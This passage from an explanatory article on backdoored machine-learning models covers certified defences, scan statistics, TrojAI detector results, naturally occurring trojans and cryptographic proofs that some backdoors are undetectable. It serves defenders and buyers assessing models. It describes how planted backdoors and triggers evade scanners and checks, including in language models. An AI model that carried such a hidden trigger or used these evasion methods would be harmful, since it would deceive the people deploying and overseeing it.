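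Voting gives the easiest guarantee to follow. Suppose a security company divides its training files into 1,000 separate groups, using a rule that places each file without regard to the others. It trains one malware detector on each group and takes a majority vote. A poisoned file is in only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the leading answer and may give one to its rival. With $n_1$ votes for the leading answer and $n_2$ for the runner-up, $r$ poisoned files therefore can't change the result if:

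$$n_1 - n_2 > 2r$$

If 700 detectors classify a program as malicious and 300 classify it as harmless, poisoning up to 199 files can't change the verdict, whatever trigger they contain. The guarantee wouldn't cover the attack by Severi and colleagues, which altered 6,000 files. It also ensures only that the verdict is the same as it would have been without the poison, and that verdict may still be wrong. Each detector is trained on only 0.1% of the data, which usually makes it less accurate, and the company has to run all 1,000 detectors on every program.

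Randomised smoothing, the approach that Reese and colleagues mention, puts a limit on the trigger's size as well. The developer trains many models on copies of the data with different random noise added, and again takes a vote. The noise drowns out a small enough trigger. With two possible answers, the trigger can't have changed the result if:

$$\sqrt{r}\,\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

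Here $r$ is the number of poisoned examples, $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the size of the change the trigger makes to each one, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $p$ is the share of votes for the winning answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% of the votes, the limit is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Changing one pixel from black (0) to white (1) has size 1, so the guarantee would cover a one-pixel trigger in one training image, but not in two, where the left-hand side is 1.41. Stronger noise raises the limit but hides real features, which makes the models less accurate.

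Both methods require control of the training, so a developer can use them but someone who has bought a finished model can't.

### When to replace the model

TrojAI's final report lists complete removal of a backdoor as "still unsolved". Reese and colleagues conclude that repairs can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that the repaired model is clean. A test after the repair covers only the triggers the defender knows about. An attacker who can try many times can still exploit a backdoor that a repair has weakened to a 5% success rate.

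Replacement is therefore usually the better choice when one activation could kill someone or let an intruder into a network. It is also usually better when the buyer has strong evidence of a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger, because the buyer then can't directly measure whether a repair has worked. Replacement is often easy, too. A company that fine-tuned a public model on its own trusted data can download a clean base model and repeat the fine-tuning, which may take less work than repairing the old model and testing the repair.

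Repairing a model makes more sense when training a new one would be very expensive and another check could catch the model's errors before they cause harm. For instance, a hospital might keep a repaired X-ray model as a second reader if a radiologist reads every scan independently.

The replacement shouldn't share the suspect model's base weights or unchecked training data, or it may have the same backdoor. Until it is ready, the buyer can combine an input filter with human review and stop the model from acting on its own, for example by requiring a person to approve payments. The buyer should also keep a copy of the old model and the suspicious inputs, since investigators may need them to identify the trigger and warn other customers.

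## How much a clean result proves

A scan that finds nothing lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor. The size of the drop depends mainly on what fraction of backdoored models the scanner misses. The remaining risk also depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan.

### From a scan result to a probability

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of a million models, the results would be:

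| Result | Backdoored | Clean | Share backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 880 | 49,950 | 1.7% |
| Passed | 120 | 949,050 | 0.013% |

A flagged model is still very probably clean. A pass lowers the risk from 0.1% to about 0.013%, or roughly 1 in 7,900.

Of the three starting figures, only the 88% comes from a measurement. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's scanner on 41 language models with a fixed-answer backdoor, and it detected 36. The 5% is an assumption, and the 1 in 1,000 is invented because no one knows the true rate.

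It is therefore more useful to know what a pass does to any starting risk. If $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then:

$$\text{odds of a backdoor after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

Here the multiplier is 0.12 / 0.95, or about 0.126, so a pass divides the odds by about 8. A flag multiplies them by $d/f$, which is 17.6. For different starting risks, this gives:

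| Risk before the scan | Risk after a flag | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.0013% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 0.013% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.13% |
| 1 in 10 | 66% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 11% |

The bottom row resembles TrojAI's test sets, where about half the models had a backdoor. If a detector's flags are right 95% of the time on those sets, they would be right less than 2% of the time where only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. A buyer with reasons for suspicion, such as an anonymous publisher and no record of the training data, should start from a row with a higher backdoor rate than a buyer who knows the supplier well.

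Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it. A hospital with one model might accept a 0.013% risk, but a public repository that scanned a million models would still be offering 120 backdoored ones for download.

A second scanner helps most if it misses different backdoors. If it also catches 88%, and its misses are unrelated to the first scanner's, it would miss about 14 of the 120. But the backdoors one scanner misses may be hard for any scanner to find. If the second catches only half of them, 60 remain undetected. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different TrojAI teams worked better than combining several from the same team, although the benefit varied on models held back from the main test.

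### What a small test can show

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested 13 clean models, and their scanner flagged none of them. That doesn't mean its false positive rate is zero. A scanner with a true rate of 5% would flag none of 13 clean models about half the time, since 0.95¹³ is 0.51. The usual way to express this uncertainty is to find the highest rate that would still produce no alarms at least 5% of the time:

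$$(1-f)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

The result is therefore compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. A developer would need to test 59 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends heavily on the scanner's false alarm rate. If the risk before scanning is 1 in 1,000, a flagged model is certain to have a backdoor when the rate is 0%, but has only a 0.4% chance of having one when the rate is 21%. Testing 13 clean models isn't enough to show where in that range the true rate lies.

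The false positive rate has much less effect on the risk after a pass. Raising it from 0% to 21% increases that risk only from 0.012% to 0.015%. The detection rate matters more, and it is uncertain too. Finding 36 of 41 backdoors is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 96%, and at 74% the risk after a pass would be 0.027%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 41 models as independent, but they all had the same trigger and target behaviour.

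### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A scanner's detection rate applies to backdoors like those in its test set, and developers mostly test on backdoors that work reliably. An attacker may accept one that works less reliably. Reese and colleagues point out that a weaker backdoor needs fewer poisoned examples, and that the signs detectors look for may be fainter in it. They tested this on models that NIST trained for TrojAI but left out of the official rounds because the triggers weren't reliable enough.

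One experiment used language models from the April 2024 round, which required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. The researchers found 12 models in which no trigger was that reliable and ran each team's best detector on them. Four of those detectors had perfect ROC-AUC scores of 1.0 in the official test, but on these 12 models their scores varied widely and at worst fell to roughly the level of random guessing. A scanner at that level flags backdoored and clean models equally often, so a pass from it would leave the risk unchanged at 0.1%.

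The other experiment, on question-answering models from 2023, gave a more encouraging result. To qualify, a model had to score above 0.75 on F1 both with and without the trigger. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the answers match the expected ones. Most of the rejected models scored 0.1 to 0.4 when the trigger was present, and none scored above 0.6. Reese and colleagues reran every detector the teams had submitted up to March 2024. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, and detectors with high scores in the official test did not lose noticeably more than the others.

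Some of the question-answering triggers hardly worked, yet most detectors still performed adequately, so an unreliable trigger doesn't necessarily make a backdoor hard to find. The language-model result also comes from only 12 backdoored models, and a trigger that worked 90% of the time would have counted as weak. The safest conclusion is that a detector needs a separate test on unreliable backdoors, even if it scored perfectly on reliable ones.

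A 2024 competition on making recovered triggers recognisable also suggests that people can miss a backdoor that works reliably. The competing methods produced pictures of the triggers for 16 backdoors in one image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. With a TrojAI method called FEUD, 85% recognised a fork, although it activated its backdoor only 31% of the time. Only 5% recognised a texture of elephant skin, which worked every time. The competitors knew these triggers in advance, so the results don't show how often a buyer would find one.

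Detectors can also depend on details a buyer can't know. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors worked well despite changes in network design or source data but were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An attacker chooses those settings and has no reason to disclose them.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The calculations so far assume that every model is either backdoored or clean. But a model can have a working trigger even if nobody tampered with it. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched for these natural trojans in 54 models from trusted sources, including the official website of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. They found 315, with at least one in every model.

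The study searched each model for triggers of the same forms as those in 20 known backdoor attacks, such as patches and colour filters. It counted a trigger only if the model was otherwise accurate, the same change worked on most inputs, and the change would not alter a person's judgement of the input.

Tao and colleagues found a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels that made VGG16, a standard image classifier, put 94% of 50,000 test photographs in the same wrong class. The patch covered 0.9% of the picture, while a planted patch they show for comparison covered 4.6%. In a popular model for judging film reviews, adding the single word "tomatoes" caused mistakes on 90% of the test sentences. The researchers attribute these natural trojans mainly to the make-up of the training data, and partly to the network's design and the training method.

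This makes both possible results of a scan harder to interpret. A scan may flag a model for a real trigger that no attacker planted. Reese and colleagues report that natural weaknesses in clean models often caused false positives in TrojAI, and that these sometimes depended on how thoroughly the developers had trained the models to resist adversarial examples. They write that the programme overcame the problem with statistical methods and patch tests, but they also list distinguishing natural from planted trojans as a subject for future research, so the problem is probably only partly solved.

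A model that passes a check may still have a natural backdoor, which is one that nobody planted. Tao and colleagues found that defences built for planted backdoors were less effective against natural ones. Natural backdoors can also make planted ones harder to find. Trigger inversion may miss a planted trigger if several classes also have small natural triggers, because then none of them stands out. A natural backdoor can be just as useful to an attacker, who needs only a copy of the model and a few sample inputs to search for it. A company that deploys a public model, or one fine-tuned from it, could therefore be exposed even if everyone in its supply chain was honest.

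Tao and colleagues report that retraining a model to resist these triggers can remove some of them. It makes sense for a buyer worried about harm rather than blame to ask how small a change can reliably fool the model, and to treat vulnerability to a very small change as a fault, whatever its origin.

### How researchers test defences

Published detection rates also tend to come from favourable conditions. The two small image datasets that dominate the 183 papers reviewed by Abad and colleagues contain far simpler images than a real product would handle. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which is much closer to real use. Most tests used simple, visible patches as triggers. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it, and hardly ever reported its running time or memory use.

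They also criticise papers for including too little information about how a defence behaves when there is no attack. Without it, a buyer can't estimate the false positive rate or how much a repair would damage a clean model.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments to see how much test conditions matter. They tested representative defences against five attacks, using four network designs and three image datasets of increasing difficulty. Performance varied substantially between set-ups, and good results on easy datasets did not carry over to realistic ones. About 80% of the papers they reviewed came with source code, so a buyer with some expertise can often repeat a test on models closer to their own.

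The review covers papers from nine leading conferences, so it may miss good evaluations published elsewhere. Its findings are still a reason to treat a detection rate reported by a defence's own developers as a best case, and to ask which models they tested, how many of those were clean, and whether anyone else has repeated the test.

In 2026, researchers also built models that pass scans and misbehave only after someone adapts them or runs them on altered hardware. A buyer therefore needs to check the deployed system as well as the delivered file.

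### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

More thorough testing would reduce these uncertainties but could not remove them all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors exist that no practical test can detect, if certain widely held assumptions in cryptography are true.

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application that reverses the model's decision, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell these changes to applicants.

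"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let $h$ be a model from an honest training procedure and $\tilde{h}$ one from a dishonest procedure. Let $D$ be any test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that a computer could run in a feasible time:

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\big| \approx 0$$

In other words, every feasible test flags backdoored models as often as clean ones, so its ROC-AUC would effectively be 0.5.

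Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in two situations. In one, the tester can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The dishonest company can then put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier using a digital signature. The model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and misbehaves if it is. Only the holder of the key can produce valid signatures, so nobody else will find one by trial and error or learn to make a new one by studying earlier examples. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, this backdoor isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who has the model file.

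In the other situation, the tester has everything, including the weights and the training data. This proof covers only two kinds of simple network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. The dishonest company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To find the backdoor, the tester would have to solve mathematical problems that experts believe are infeasible. For one of the networks, these are lattice problems, which are also the basis for some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

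### What the theorem leaves open

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can detect every possible backdoor. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than the theorem supports. The theorem doesn't rule out detecting backdoors planted by ordinary means, and in tests, trigger inversion and weight analysis often find them.

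Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable even to a tester who has the weights, but their proof doesn't cover the networks that most companies use, in which training adjusts every layer. They call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned data, which they write would "likely fail to be undetectable" because methods such as Spectral Signatures can find its traces.

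The backdoor in the network whose security rests on lattice problems is also less powerful than it first appears. Its key is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every input, so anyone who sees an input with and without the pattern can copy it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes that fool this network more effectively than the key does. The backdoor therefore gives its maker no real advantage.

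Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a restricted class of deeper networks. In this class, honestly trained and backdoored models are so statistically similar that even unlimited computing power would hardly help tell them apart. The backdoor also has a different effect, letting its maker find pairs of clearly different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. Such pairs exist in honestly trained models too, but no one can feasibly find them. The maker of a backdoored model differs from an honest developer only in knowing how to find some of them. For these networks, inspecting the weights can't show whether a model has a backdoor, because that depends on what its maker knows.

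#### Poisoned data can't hide a rule this well

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison training data can't achieve the same secrecy. The proof covers backdoors that reach the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. For such a backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the attacker's rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training, so the attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

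Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker used 10,000 examples with triggers to train each model to respond to a secret rule, and the defender trained a copy of the original model to recognise the rule from labelled examples. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new inputs that met the rule from those that didn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

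| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16 numbers is in the upper half of its range | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers is in the upper half of its range | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

In the second row, the attacker's models learned to separate most of their training examples but couldn't separate new ones, so the backdoor was useless.

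This is useful to an investigator who has already collected triggered inputs after an incident. It is much less useful to a buyer whose scan has just found nothing, because Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule of a known backdoor, not detecting whether one exists, and the buyer has no labelled triggers to learn from. In a further experiment, Kaneko used the scanner PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked well when the rule required one or two particular phrases, but when it required ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also targeted the attacker's chosen response, which a buyer wouldn't normally know.

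### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to make a backdoor harmless even if it is undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss several ways to do this in their 2022 paper. One is for the client to require cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure. The client would also have to supply or verify the random numbers, since tampering with them is enough to plant the backdoor. Such proofs add a lot of computation, and they suit a client who already knows how to train the model and is only renting computers.

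A defender can also run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. A small, precisely calculated change by an attacker then has little effect. But the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) consider this kind of smoothing ineffective against malicious backdoors, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs near the one that matters. They propose running the model on entirely different inputs instead. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

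Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, with results that wrap around to 0 after a large limit, such as 999,999. Suppose it gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random, including 27 + 58. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 27 + 40 and 58 − 40 instead. The answers are 67 and 18, which the program then adds to get 85. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 201 times, with a new random number each time, and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer falls below 0.1%, even if the user doesn't know which questions the program gets wrong.

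This works because addition lets the user calculate one answer from several others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the correct answers are close to certain simple functions. For linear and polynomial functions, their method cleans the answer to one input at a time. For another class, which includes small decision trees, it produces a whole clean model. Either way, the result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, and the defender doesn't need to see the weights.

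The guarantee depends on the true relationship between inputs and answers, which the attacker doesn't control. But the defender has to know that this relationship is simple enough, and no such method can work for every kind of data. A basic scoring task might be close to linear, but the link between the pixels of a chest X-ray and a diagnosis almost certainly isn't. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually help with real models.

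Christiano and colleagues studied a related problem in 2025, in which the attacker chooses the backdoored function and the defender has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. According to Kaneko's summary, defence is feasible whenever the model belongs to a class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is not feasible for the much broader class of all reasonably sized circuits, under a strong cryptographic assumption. The attacker in their setup can specify the function directly, as a dishonest supplier could, whereas someone who only poisons data has to rely on training to produce it.
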